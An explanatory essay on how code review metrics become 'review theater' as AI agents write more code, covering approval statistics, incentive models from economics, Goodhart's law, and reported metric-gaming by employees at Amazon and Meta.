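# How organizational incentives turn code review metrics into theater when AI writes the code

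## Code review, its metrics, and what makes them theater

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Michael Fagan formalized the practice at IBM in 1976 as a line-by-line inspection in long group meetings. Most companies and open-source projects today use a lighter version, in which colleagues read the change in an online tool when they have time, leave comments, and click a button to approve it.

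The tool logs each of these steps, so a company can easily count approvals, comments and hours, and use the counts to judge how well review works. But the log does not show whether reviewers found the faults in the code. Review can produce good counts while finding almost nothing, a condition called *review theater*. It is older than AI, but it matters more now that AI systems write much of the code and the same reviewers have far more of it to review.

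### One change, from author to merge

When a developer at Meta wants to alter how an online shop calculates refunds, her proposed edit is a *change*. Meta's engineers call it a diff, and users of GitHub, a large code-hosting site, call it a pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how the change is reviewed. She writes down what it does and how to test it, submits it to a tool named Phabricator, and asks one or more reviewers to look. They comment on particular lines, and she sends revised versions until a reviewer accepts the change or she abandons it. Acceptance is the *approval*, the recorded decision that the change may merge, or join the shared code. An approval is a *sign-off* if a rule requires it to come from a named or senior person, who then answers for the change.

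Automated tests run as well. *Coverage* is the share of the code that the tests run. A test can run a line without checking that its result is correct, so some teams also compute a *mutation score*, the share of small, deliberately inserted faults that make at least one test fail. Meta then releases the change in stages, first to a small group, while engineers watch the logs so they can withdraw it quickly.

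Suppose the new code pays a refund twice when the customer clicks twice. That is a *defect*, a fault that would make the software behave wrongly or insecurely. If the reviewer misses it and customers discover it after the release, it becomes an *escaped defect*. The *detection rate* is the share of defects in reviewed changes that review finds. It is hard to measure because the total includes defects nobody has found. A company can place known faults in the code, called *seeded defects*, to see how many its reviewers catch. It can also pay for a *security audit*, a search for vulnerabilities in finished code, separate from the review that approved it.

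Other numbers are easy to collect. Phabricator timestamps every action by authors and reviewers, so Adams and colleagues can report how long changes stay open and what share of them get a review within 24 hours. Any number about review becomes a *review metric* once someone uses it to judge review. Meta also counts how often it reverses a change and how often a change causes an incident in the live product. These two counts come closer to measuring whether review catches faults, because they reflect faults that got through, but they miss any fault that nobody notices.

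Even a plain count of comments can mislead, because programs that run tests or update dependencies post in the same threads as people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) warns that these automated messages can make review effort look greater than it was unless someone separates them from human comments.

### How much of the code agents write

A *coding agent* is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. An *AI reviewer* is an AI system that comments on, approves or rejects a change. Large software companies now routinely use both.

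One of the highest published figures for agents comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI company filed with the US securities regulator on October 26. Montoro (2026) reported in the Infobae article *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company's model Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. According to the filing, engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line.

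Montoro points out that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of edits, and does not give the share of generated code that reaches users without a person changing it. The 45-fold figure therefore measures only volume, but reviewers have to read that volume. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading a colleague's code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read that colleague's output at the same pace. Either people read much less of each change, or software reads it for them. Anthropic lists code review among Claude's jobs.

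Meta's growth is slower and better described. Adams and colleagues found that the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to agents. Significant lines per change that a human merged rose 105.9%. If both figures hold for the same changes, each developer now sends about three times as many lines to review as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups at Meta have thousands of changes waiting.

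The evidence for developers in general is thinner. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Agents often pause mid-task to ask the user for permission to run a command or read a file. In the paper's own survey of 203 people who use agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command approved this way can delete data or expose a password and leave no trace in the code change that a reviewer later reads.

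Agarwal and colleagues followed a sample of public GitHub projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written changes. This may be a recovery of oversight, but for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. The researchers consider both choices defensible.

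### What review is for

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) asked developers at Microsoft whether finding defects is what they want from code review. They watched and interviewed 17 people doing reviews, sorted 570 review comments by topic, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers and testers. They identified six purposes, listed here in the order of importance that the programmers gave them.

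| Purpose | What it covers | Ranked first by (of 873) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Errors in logic or design | 383 |
| Code improvement | Readability, consistency, removal of unused code | 337 |
| Alternative solutions | A better way to do the same job | 147 |
| Knowledge transfer | Author and reviewer learn from each other | 73 |
| Team awareness | Colleagues know what is changing, and nobody changes code in secret | 75 |
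| Shared ownership | More than one person understands each part of the code | 51 |

The first choices add up to more than 873, so they can't be treated as shares of one total. The order is still clear enough, and managers agreed on the top choice, with 44% of them also putting defects first.

Of the 570 comments, 165 (29%) were about code improvement and 78 (14%) were about defects. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five comments concerned security. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that review does not deliver what programmers and managers mainly expect of it.

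That conclusion is probably right, but the 14% is easy to misread as a detection rate. It is a share of comments, not of defects, and nobody knew how many defects those changes contained. If there were only a hundred, 78 comments would be a good result. Bacchelli and Bird considered the possibility that the changes had few real defects, but set it aside because developers complained in interviews that reviewers go for easy errors. Their sample also left out discussions with fewer than two comments, so it excludes changes approved without comment.

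Only 12 comments were about knowledge transfer, but a low count is even less informative here because reviewers can learn from code without commenting on it. If a reviewer comes to understand the refund code, her knowledge will help the next person who repairs it, but the log shows only her approval. Review may therefore be worthwhile even when it finds few defects.

People disagree about whether that benefit survives automation. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people can, including knowledge transfer, because an agent can write an explanation and update the documentation each time a change merges. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, expects companies to automate defect detection and then discover that review was also how junior engineers learned to think like senior ones. Monperrus does see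 a real risk that informal conversation between colleagues will dwindle, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it. Neither essay measures what people learn. The disagreement depends on whether engineers would study an explanation of a change they no longer have to approve, which seems doubtful when they are busy.

What a team learns from code review doesn't make an approval better evidence that the code is free of defects, because a team can learn a great deal from reading each other's code and still let nearly every defect through.

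### A working definition of review theater

The word "theater" in this sense comes from physical security. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, coined "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for countermeasures that "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in Popik, *Security Theater*). Schneier's *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) gives the examples of guards who look at photo ID in office lobbies and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports after the September 11 attacks with no bullets in their guns.

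The visible part of code review is the approval, and what matters is whether a defect would have prevented it. P(approve | defect) is the probability that reviewers approve a change that has a defect, and P(approve | no defect) is the probability that they approve one that doesn't. An approval is theater to the degree that these two probabilities are close. If they are equal, an approval gives no reason for more confidence that the change is safe. This definition leaves out feelings, which are central to Schneier's idea, and sets no cut-off at which theater begins.

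An invented example shows the size of the effect. Authors submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective, for a defect share of 10% before review. Three groups review the same changes. The first approves 95 of the defective changes and 891 of the 900 sound ones. The second approves 40 of the defective changes and 855 of the sound ones. The third decides each change by coin toss, without reading it.

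| Reviewers | Defective changes approved (of 100) | Sound changes approved (of 900) | Approval rate | Defective share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 95 | 891 | 98.6% | 9.6% |
| Second group | 40 | 855 | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| Coin-tossers | 50 | 450 | 50.0% | 10.0% |

The first group approves 986 changes, of which 95, or 9.6%, are defective. Its reviews lower the defect share by less than half a percentage point. The second group's reviews cut the share to less than half of what it was before review.

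Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in an easier form. The odds that an approved change is defective equal the odds before review, here 100 to 900 or 0.111, multiplied by P(approve | defect) / P(approve | no defect). This ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or 0.96, for the first group, so approval barely changes the odds. It is 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42, for the second group and exactly 1 for the coin-tossers.

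The approval rate is little help in telling these groups apart. The coin-tossers reject half of all changes, so they look like the strictest reviewers in the company. A 98.6% approval rate is not necessarily a bad sign, because in a team where only 14 of 1,000 changes are defective, reviewers who reject only those 14 would have the same rate and a perfect record. Inspecting the rejections wouldn't help much either. The first group rejects 14 changes, of which 5 are defective. That is 36%, well above the 10% among all changes, so a manager who looked only at the rejections would think the group was fairly good at spotting defects, even though it had let the other 95 defective changes into the product.

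Reviewers rarely reject a change outright. They ask the author to fix it, then approve the fixed version. The definition should therefore count a defective change as approved only if the defect is still there at approval. Otherwise, a team that found every defect and had the author fix it would look like pure theater, because it would eventually approve every change.

The two probabilities also depend on the kind of defect. The same reviewer may reliably notice a wrong condition but never notice a hole in the login procedure. Her approval would then be good evidence about wrong conditions but theater when it comes to login security. A single overall figure would average the two cases.

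The definition also leaves out the effect of review on how authors write code. Adams and colleagues note that review encourages authors to keep their standards high, because they know that colleagues will look. If this is true, review could lower the 10% at the start of the example, even where approvals carry no information. The effect is probably weaker when an agent writes the code, since an agent has no standing among colleagues to protect, although the person who directs it does.

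Monperrus believes that human review of agent-written code is already close to the first group's position. He says people approve the code because it looks correct, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. He may well be right, but his position paper has no new data, and the work he cites there is an older study of review at Microsoft. In terms of the example, his claim is about two probabilities that someone would have to estimate by planting defects or tracing escaped ones.

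### What theater is not

*Gaming* a metric means deliberately raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. A reviewer who splits one remark into five comments because her manager counts comments is gaming. Theater requires no such intention. A team can approve defective and sound changes at the same rate while everyone on it believes that the system works. Gaming can also occur without theater. The reviewer who left five comments may have read the code carefully, so her comment count is inflated but her approval is still some evidence that the change is sound.

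*Surrogation* is a change in belief in which someone comes to treat a metric as the goal it stands for. Suppose a manager adopts the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours as a rough sign of healthy review. A year later, that share is all she means by "review quality". Her reviewers may be excellent, but if they get worse while the share stays the same, she will not notice. Organizations drift into gaming and surrogation because of what they reward.

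Sincere but weak review is harder to separate from theater. Suppose reviewers try hard and approve 70 of the 100 defective changes along with 880 of the sound ones. Then 7.4% of the changes they approve are defective. That is a poor result for honest work, but it is better than the first group's 9.6%, so their review should be called partly theater at most. If equally sincere reviewers caught no defects at all, their approvals would be as uninformative as coin tosses and would count as theater, because the term describes the approval and not the reviewer's character.

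The remedy for poor reviews depends on whether the reviewers are sincerely trying. In the survey by Bacchelli and Bird, 91% of respondents needed longer to review files they did not know, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. Respondents also rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of the change. Reviewers who fail because they do not understand the code need smaller changes, better explanations, or a colleague who knows the files to take their place, but those who skip the reading because they face no consequences need a different remedy.

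Some reviews serve purposes other than finding bugs. One Microsoft developer whom Bacchelli and Bird observed added a mailing list as an optional reviewer so that the whole team would hear about his change. Nobody on the list had promised to look for bugs, and their silence misled no one. The practice becomes misleading when someone later counts those people as reviewers or tells a customer that the team "reviewed" the code.

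### Three hard cases

An expert reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong, and approve it without comment. She would have rejected it if it had paid refunds twice. She is much more likely to approve sound code than defective code, so her approval is good evidence that the code is sound. Yet her entry in the log is identical to that of a colleague who never opened the file. The two reviewers differ in how they would have treated a defective change. That cannot be determined from a single approval, so approvals without comments do not prove neglect.

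Another reviewer leaves ten comments on style and misses the bug. A senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird that he had seen reviews in which someone "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues". One miss proves little, because even the second group in the example lets through 40 defective changes in 100. But several interviewees thought that some reviewers write style comments to avoid the harder work. If this reviewer regularly checks only style, her approval is theater with respect to bugs, and her comment count makes her look more careful than the silent expert. Her comments may still be good, and they serve code improvement, which 337 of the surveyed programmers put first.

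The last case is a signature that a company wants only so that it will know whom to blame. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) discusses the electronic ankle bracelets that hospitals put on newborn babies to prevent abduction. Schneier estimated the risk of abduction at 1 in 375,000 and judged that the bracelets mainly reassure mothers, but he defended them, partly because they also protect the hospital if a parent sues. A signature on a code change can protect a company in the same way. If the signer approves every change without checking it, the signature is useless as evidence about defects but still gives the company someone to blame. If fear of blame makes the signer read the changes and stop defective ones, the signature is no longer theater, whatever the company's motive.

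Monperrus would hand most review to agents, except for high-risk changes and regulated code where the law requires a named human to answer for the result. That person would have fewer changes to read, which should help with the time pressure. But Monperrus also argues that people who read an agent's code on a screen are badly placed to catch its subtler errors, and the person answering for the code would have the same difficulty.

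## Why organizations reward the signal and not the finding

A manager can easily see that a reviewer approved eight changes before lunch, but not that the fifth one issues refunds twice. If the bug surfaces months later, she is unlikely to connect it with that review. Organizations tend to reward what managers can see, so a reviewer who reads carefully can be rewarded less, even at a company that would benefit from careful reading.

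### One reviewer's choice

Suppose a reviewer can skim a change in 10 minutes or read it carefully in 50. Skimming finds 10% of defects and careful reading finds 60%. One change in ten has a defect, and each missed defect creates 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, of extra work for the firm. These numbers are invented to illustrate the conflict.

On average, careful reading saves the firm 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1) × 1,200 = 60 minutes per review. The reading itself takes 40 extra minutes, so the firm's net saving is 20 minutes.

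The reviewer spends an extra 40 minutes reading carefully and gets no credit for the 60 minutes of repair work this saves. The colleagues who would have had to repair the defect don't know they benefited, because it never reached them. Careful reading also makes her look worse in the log, since in 500 minutes she can approve 50 changes by skimming but only 10 by reading. Anyone who counts approvals will conclude that skimming made her five times as productive. If she considered only her own time, she would read carefully only if she had to do at least two-thirds of the repair work herself, since two-thirds of 60 minutes is 40.

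Careful reading doesn't always benefit the firm, either. If fewer than one change in 15 has a defect, the expected saving from careful reading drops below 40 minutes, and skimming is better for everyone. A firm that doesn't know its defect rate can't tell whether skimming saves or wastes money.

Requiring a second approver looks like an obvious fix. The table shows what two reviewers find together if they miss defects independently.

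| Her colleague | Joint detection if she skims | Joint detection if she reads carefully | Time her careful reading saves the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims | 19% | 64% | 54 minutes |
| Reads carefully | 64% | 84% | 24 minutes |

Suppose a reviewer works alone and bears all the time lost to defects she misses. Reading carefully takes her 40 minutes and saves her 60, so she does it and finds 60% of defects. The firm then adds a second approver and splits the blame equally. Careful reading now saves at most 54 minutes in total, and her half is 27. It still takes her 40, so she skims, and her colleague does the same for the same reason. Together they find 19% of defects, while the log shows twice as many approvals as before.

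Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and some would feel fully responsible no matter how many names were on the change. In that case one of the two would still read carefully, but the other would have little reason to, because a second careful reading saves only 24 minutes.

### Two tasks, one of them measured

Economists have studied the general form of the reviewer's problem since the 1990s. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the duties. Its main example is teachers whose pay depends on test scores, which leave out curiosity and creative thinking.

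Let t₁ be a reviewer's effort on throughput, meaning the number of changes she gets through, and t₂ her effort on scrutiny. The firm observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise, and pays her a wage of αx + β. Here β is her fixed salary and α is the reward for each unit of measured throughput, which could be a bonus or a better chance of promotion. Her effort costs her C(t₁ + t₂), which depends on the total, so an hour spent on either task makes a further hour of either one more tiring.

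A reviewer adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more equals its cost. For throughput, this means α = C′(t₁ + t₂), where α is the reward for one more unit of effort and C′ is its cost, which depends on her total effort, t₁ + t₂. More scrutiny has the same cost but no reward, so she will do both only if α is zero. If α is positive, she always gains more from an hour of throughput than from an hour of scrutiny, so she does no scrutiny.

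This is too stark, because people do get something out of careful work. Let v(t₂) be the reviewer's own satisfaction from scrutiny. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same form for a contractor who owns her equipment and therefore gains by looking after it. Leaving out the fixed salary and the risk from noise, the reviewer now maximizes

αt₁ + v(t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂)

and, if she does some of both tasks, she settles where v′(t₂) = α = C′(t₁ + t₂). Her last hour of reading has to be worth as much to her as an hour of throughput. If each further hour of reading satisfies her less than the one before, v″ is negative, and dt₂/dα = 1/v″(t₂) is negative too. Stronger pay for throughput always lowers scrutiny.

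Suppose v′(t₂) = 30 − 10t₂, in dollars per hour. The reviewer then reads carefully for two hours a day when α is $10, for one hour when it is $20, and not at all when it is $30. Her total effort rises with α, because C′ must rise to match α. Her manager sees her working harder and getting through more work.

How strongly should a firm pay for throughput, then? For the case where it cannot measure the second task at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive

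α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the firm of a little more throughput and a little more scrutiny. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the amounts by which effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure, so the denominator lowers the pay when the measure is unreliable. The numerator matters more here. If throughput is worth $60 an hour, scrutiny is worth $90, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the numerator is 60 − (90 × 0.5) = 15, whereas it would be 60 if the firm ignored scrutiny.

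Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Code review doesn't quite meet that condition, since nine out of ten unread changes in the example would work. Their analysis of job design is more directly useful because it concludes that only one person should be responsible for each task, which agrees with the arithmetic of the second approver.

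### Why a bad measure survives

The employer in this model knows exactly what the measure leaves out, but real managers often don't. In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, Austin (1996) combined an economic model with interviews with eight software measurement experts to find out why measurement so often goes wrong and why firms keep doing it. He calls the failure *dysfunction*, which Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister describe in the foreword as a number that goes up "comfortingly" while the outcome it is meant to track gets worse. In one of Austin's cases, an employment agency, staff who interview job-seekers earnestly still achieve nothing if nobody contacts employers.

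Austin distinguishes measurement meant to motivate people from measurement meant to inform managers. The same number can do either, depending on how managers use it. It informs best when people act as if nobody were measuring them, but employees want to look good to whoever rewards them. Austin therefore rejects the popular comparison of a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments. To make it accurate, he would add gremlins who control both the wing flaps and the readings, and who fear that the pilot will replace them. A team's median review time might be reliable information for years, but once reviewers suspect that it affects promotions, they will try to improve the number, even if nobody has announced a target.

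*‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The multitask model describes lost effort, but Goodhart's law describes lost information, which can occur even if nobody works less carefully. Suppose a firm's careful reviewers have always left more comments than its careless ones. If the firm starts to reward comments, the careless reviewers catch up, and the count no longer separates the two groups, even though everyone reviews the code as carefully as before.

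People can also come to treat the metric as the goal, a change of belief called surrogation. In experiments that Choi, Hecht and Tayler published in 2012 as *Lost in Translation*, people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategy were more likely to confuse the measure with the strategy than people whose pay depended on several. The participants weren't reviewing code, so the size of the effect in a software team is unknown. But surrogation would explain why the manager who introduced a metric often doesn't object when it goes wrong. Such a manager no longer minds the lack of scrutiny, whereas the firm in the multitask model still wants it.

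*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, helps explain why an organization would keep a procedure that its own staff know to be empty. It argues that organizations adopt many formal procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, and that having them brings legitimacy and resources. When such a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organization quietly separates the two and avoids looking closely. A software company whose customers ask whether two people approve every change has a reason to collect approvals even if nobody reads the code. It has nothing to gain from measuring how many defects those approvals stop, and the result could embarrass it.

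Austin has a similar suspicion. He first gives an "earnest" explanation of dysfunction, in which managers misread their own measures. He then gives a "cynical" one, because it is hard to believe that managers who have been through the same failure several times are still making an honest mistake.

### What companies counted in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent cases involve AI use. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. Staff could also see their rank on KiroRank, an employee-built leaderboard of activity on the company's coding platform. It tracked tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that KiroRank was a beta version that only some staff used. The company also told employees that usage figures would not count in their performance evaluations.

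But several employees told the Financial Times that they believed managers were watching the figures anyway, and some reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb the rankings. One told the technology news site 404 Media that they cheated after management said they weren't using AI enough. We can't tell from these few accounts how common this was, but they fit Austin's argument, because a number motivates people if they believe someone will judge them by it, whatever the official policy is.

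Amazon closed its KiroRank leaderboard on May 29, 2026, saying it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. The Decoder reports that senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff not to use AI for its own sake.

Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments" instead. The Decoder explains these as AI-generated code that is actually useful, but the Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, describes them as AI-assisted code that ships. Shipped code is a better measure of AI use than tokens because pointless prompts can't raise it. It also depends much more directly on code review, since a change normally ships only after a reviewer approves it, and any defect the reviewer finds will delay it. Unless Amazon subtracts code that later fails, developers score better when reviewers find nothing.

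At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that ranked about 85,000 workers by how many AI tokens they used. Roytburg reports that total usage passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. The leaderboard came down after press coverage. Meta doesn't seem to have required anyone to compete on it, but its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, publicly endorsed the thinking behind it. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was 5 to 10 times as productive as a result. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately waste tokens to reach usage figures they treat as targets.

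A survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the company Adaptavist suggests that the pressure extends beyond the largest firms (Sugue, 2026, *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure*). In the survey, 52% said they use AI more than necessary to meet their organization's expectations, and 47% said their employer assesses them by their volume of AI use, not by how good their work is. For 58%, using AI was becoming a formal performance metric. The survey measured developers' impressions of their employers rather than the employers' policies. Some companies do grade AI use openly, though not always by volume. The security company Mimecast includes it in performance reviews but gives no credit for time saved (Stoller, 2026, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*).

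Counts of merged changes and review times are now easy to get as well. GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) announced daily figures for each codebase on how many changes merged and how long each stage took: the wait for a first review, the time from first to final review, and the time from final review to merge. For now, the figures cover only changes that people both wrote and reviewed. GitHub sets no goals for these numbers, but its customers can. Meta already tracks the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours. If a company made that share a goal, skimming would be the quickest way to reach it, since a skimmer in the earlier example clears the queue five times as fast.

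Job cuts strengthen all of these incentives. Amazon announced in October 2025 that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, but didn't say how many of the affected employees reviewed code. When reviewers leave and the number of changes doesn't fall, each careful review delays more of the work that managers count. Fear also plays a part, with 37% of developers in the Adaptavist survey worried that they could lose their job if they didn't use AI.

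The companies in these reports rewarded people for using AI and shipping code, which raises the number of changes to review. No company asked for careless review, but the reward for scrutinizing changes stayed the same.

### Who pays for the reading

The developer who gets credit for an AI-written change is usually not the one who has to check it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Of these, 77.8% had seen more changes to review since AI-written changes became common in their projects. One respondent complained of work that saves the author ten minutes but takes the reviewer an hour. The researchers call this burden *reviewability debt*. It arises when a change looks complete but its author hasn't settled what it is for, how far it reaches, whether it works, or who will look after it.

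The survey also asked how willing people were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. For changes meant to reorganize code without altering its behavior, 52.3% were willing if a person had written the change and only 19.7% if an AI had. The gap was smaller for simple cleanup, at 86.2% versus 73.6%. These gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship because the question about AI-written changes always came second and specifically mentioned additional *human* explanation.

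Respondents say they demand more of AI-written changes, not less, but their demands fit the multitask model. Most want passing tests and a clear description before they start, and 64.9% are more likely to postpone or skip a change with a vague AI-generated description. Such a request takes the reviewer a minute and hands work back to the author, while careful reading would take the reviewer 50 minutes. The model predicts that reviewers who aren't rewarded for scrutiny will prefer the quicker defense. The survey also reveals little about bonuses and promotions, because respondents were recruited largely through public software projects, where many reviewers have no employer's targets to meet.

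Agarwal and colleagues looked for causes in what developers write about review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, took a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and had a language model label the claims in them. They then used those labels to build a causal theory, mostly by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

Its main path starts with a larger volume of changes, which increases the review load. Under a heavier load, reviewers read less deeply and care less about reviewing well. In one text, an engineer has 200 AI-generated changes to review in a *sprint*, a planning period that often lasts two weeks. That is 20 per working day, and at 50 minutes each, reading them carefully would take her almost 17 hours a day.

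The theory also holds that AI-written code makes a reviewer less careful because it looks polished. Often nobody can explain why the code was written that way, so she has to reconstruct the intent. Shallow reading also gives her less practice, which makes her worse at reading the next change. According to the theory, review improves when a team keeps people accountable and refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse.

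These links change how long careful reading takes and how much it catches, which the incentive models leave out. In the earlier example of the reviewer's choice, if reconstructing the intent raises the extra reading time from 40 minutes to 60, the firm no longer gains anything. If polish lowers her detection rate from 60% to 40%, careful reading saves only 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,200 = 36 minutes but takes an extra 40. Either way, even a firm with perfect incentives would stop asking for careful reading, so better rewards alone would not bring it back.

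Both studies recorded opinions and reasoning, and neither measured how many defects anyone found. Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as proposed, not validated, and warn that their sources overrepresent early adopters and include vendors promoting their products. A link in the theory means that developers argue for it. The survey recorded what reviewers say they do, and they may be less careful when many changes are waiting.

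### Pride and on-call duty

Many engineers would say this picture is too bleak because reviewers already have incentives to be careful. They enjoy catching a nasty bug and would be ashamed to have approved it. Many teams also have an on-call rota, in which engineers take turns responding when the live product fails, so a reviewer who approves code carelessly may be woken at night to deal with the failure.

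The theory allows for this. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to some limit, so a fixed wage gets some effort out of them. Austin's model also includes internal motivation. The outcome depends on how much of the gap these motives fill.

On-call duty gives a reviewer only part of the incentive she needs to read carefully. Suppose careful reading takes her 40 minutes and saves 60 minutes of repair work, and whoever is on call does all the repairs for defects that surface that week. If she is one of eight people on the rota, her share of the saving is 7.5 minutes, so pride would have to be worth another 32.5 minutes before she would choose to read carefully. In a team of two, her share is 30 minutes and pride needs to cover only 10. The objection that on-call duty and pride motivate careful review is therefore quite strong for small teams that run what they build, but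 weak for a large company where one group approves the code and another answers the alarm.

Developers' pride in programming may not extend to reviewing. Houck cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend only about 7% of their time on code review. In a 40-hour week, that is less than three hours, or three careful readings. An analysis by the developer-productivity company DX found that the median code change had grown by 64%.

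Some of a reviewer's motivation also comes from the author. Rahman and colleagues asked how it feels to review code that someone worked hard on, compared with code that came from a prompt. Of the 128 answers they could classify, 57% described putting more effort into a review when the author had visibly made an effort, and 45% described treating prompt-only changes as something to audit. An audit may well find more defects than a friendly review, but people who reviewed code as a favor to a colleague have less reason to do so when the colleague's agent wrote it.

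## What approvals and review comments reveal about scrutiny

If incentives push reviewers to skim, review records should show it, perhaps as more approvals without comments, fewer comments per line, or faster merges. Researchers have looked for these signs in public and company records, first for code written by people and then for code written by agents. They found many, but these are hard to interpret. Reviewers comment on many things besides defects, and a reviewer may leave no comment because she didn't read the change or because she read it and found no problems.

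### What reviewers comment on

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sorted 759 problems found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews. About 75% did not affect the software's visible behavior but concerned *evolvability*, or how easily someone can understand the code and change it later. The remaining quarter were defects that made the software behave wrongly.

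In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft point to a possible defect, close to the 14% that Bacchelli and Bird had counted there. Both figures are probably lower than Mäntylä and Lassenius's 25% partly because they are shares of all comments, including questions and thanks, while the 25% is a share of problems only.

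A much larger count found a similar pattern in recent years. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, each attached to particular lines of code and labeled by topic using a language model. About half of the conversations that people started were about code improvement. People also wrote 25,673 suggestions with replacement code that the author could accept directly, but only 616 of these (2.4%) addressed defects. The share is probably so low because reviewers who spot a serious fault are more likely to describe it than to write the repair in a comment box.

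A comment count is therefore a poor substitute for a count of defects found. Suppose a team's reviewers write 100 comments in the spring, 15 of them about possible defects, and 120 in the fall, 5 of them about possible defects. The total has risen by a fifth, but comments about possible defects, which programmers say they value most, have fallen by two-thirds. The manager would have to read the comments to notice the drop.

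### Silence and later defects

Comment counts could still be useful if changes that attract discussion have fewer defects later. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) tested this on three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They measured *review coverage*, the share of changes that anyone reviewed, and *participation*, which reflects how much reviewers engaged with the changes. They estimated that low review coverage was associated with up to two additional defects per component after release, and low participation with up to five.

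This is the best-known evidence that discussion matters, but it did not hold up well. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, reanalyzed the original data and added data from Google's Chrome browser. In both datasets, the apparent influence of the review measures varied greatly with the other variables in the statistical model. Models without any review measures predicted defects as well or better. The strongest predictors were a file's past defects, its size and who wrote it.

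The researchers then used a Bayesian network, a model of which variables affect which others, to find out why. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that had already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. This can make a lack of discussion look harmful even if discussion prevents no defects. Suppose a project has 100 changes to troubled files, where 30% of changes cause a later defect, and 100 changes to stable files, where 5% do. Reviewers discuss 20 of the changes to troubled files and 80 of the changes to stable ones. Even if discussion has no effect, 25% of the undiscussed changes will cause a later defect, compared with 10% of the discussed ones.

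| Files | Changes not discussed | Later defects | Changes discussed | Later defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Stable | 20 | 1 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 100 | 10 |

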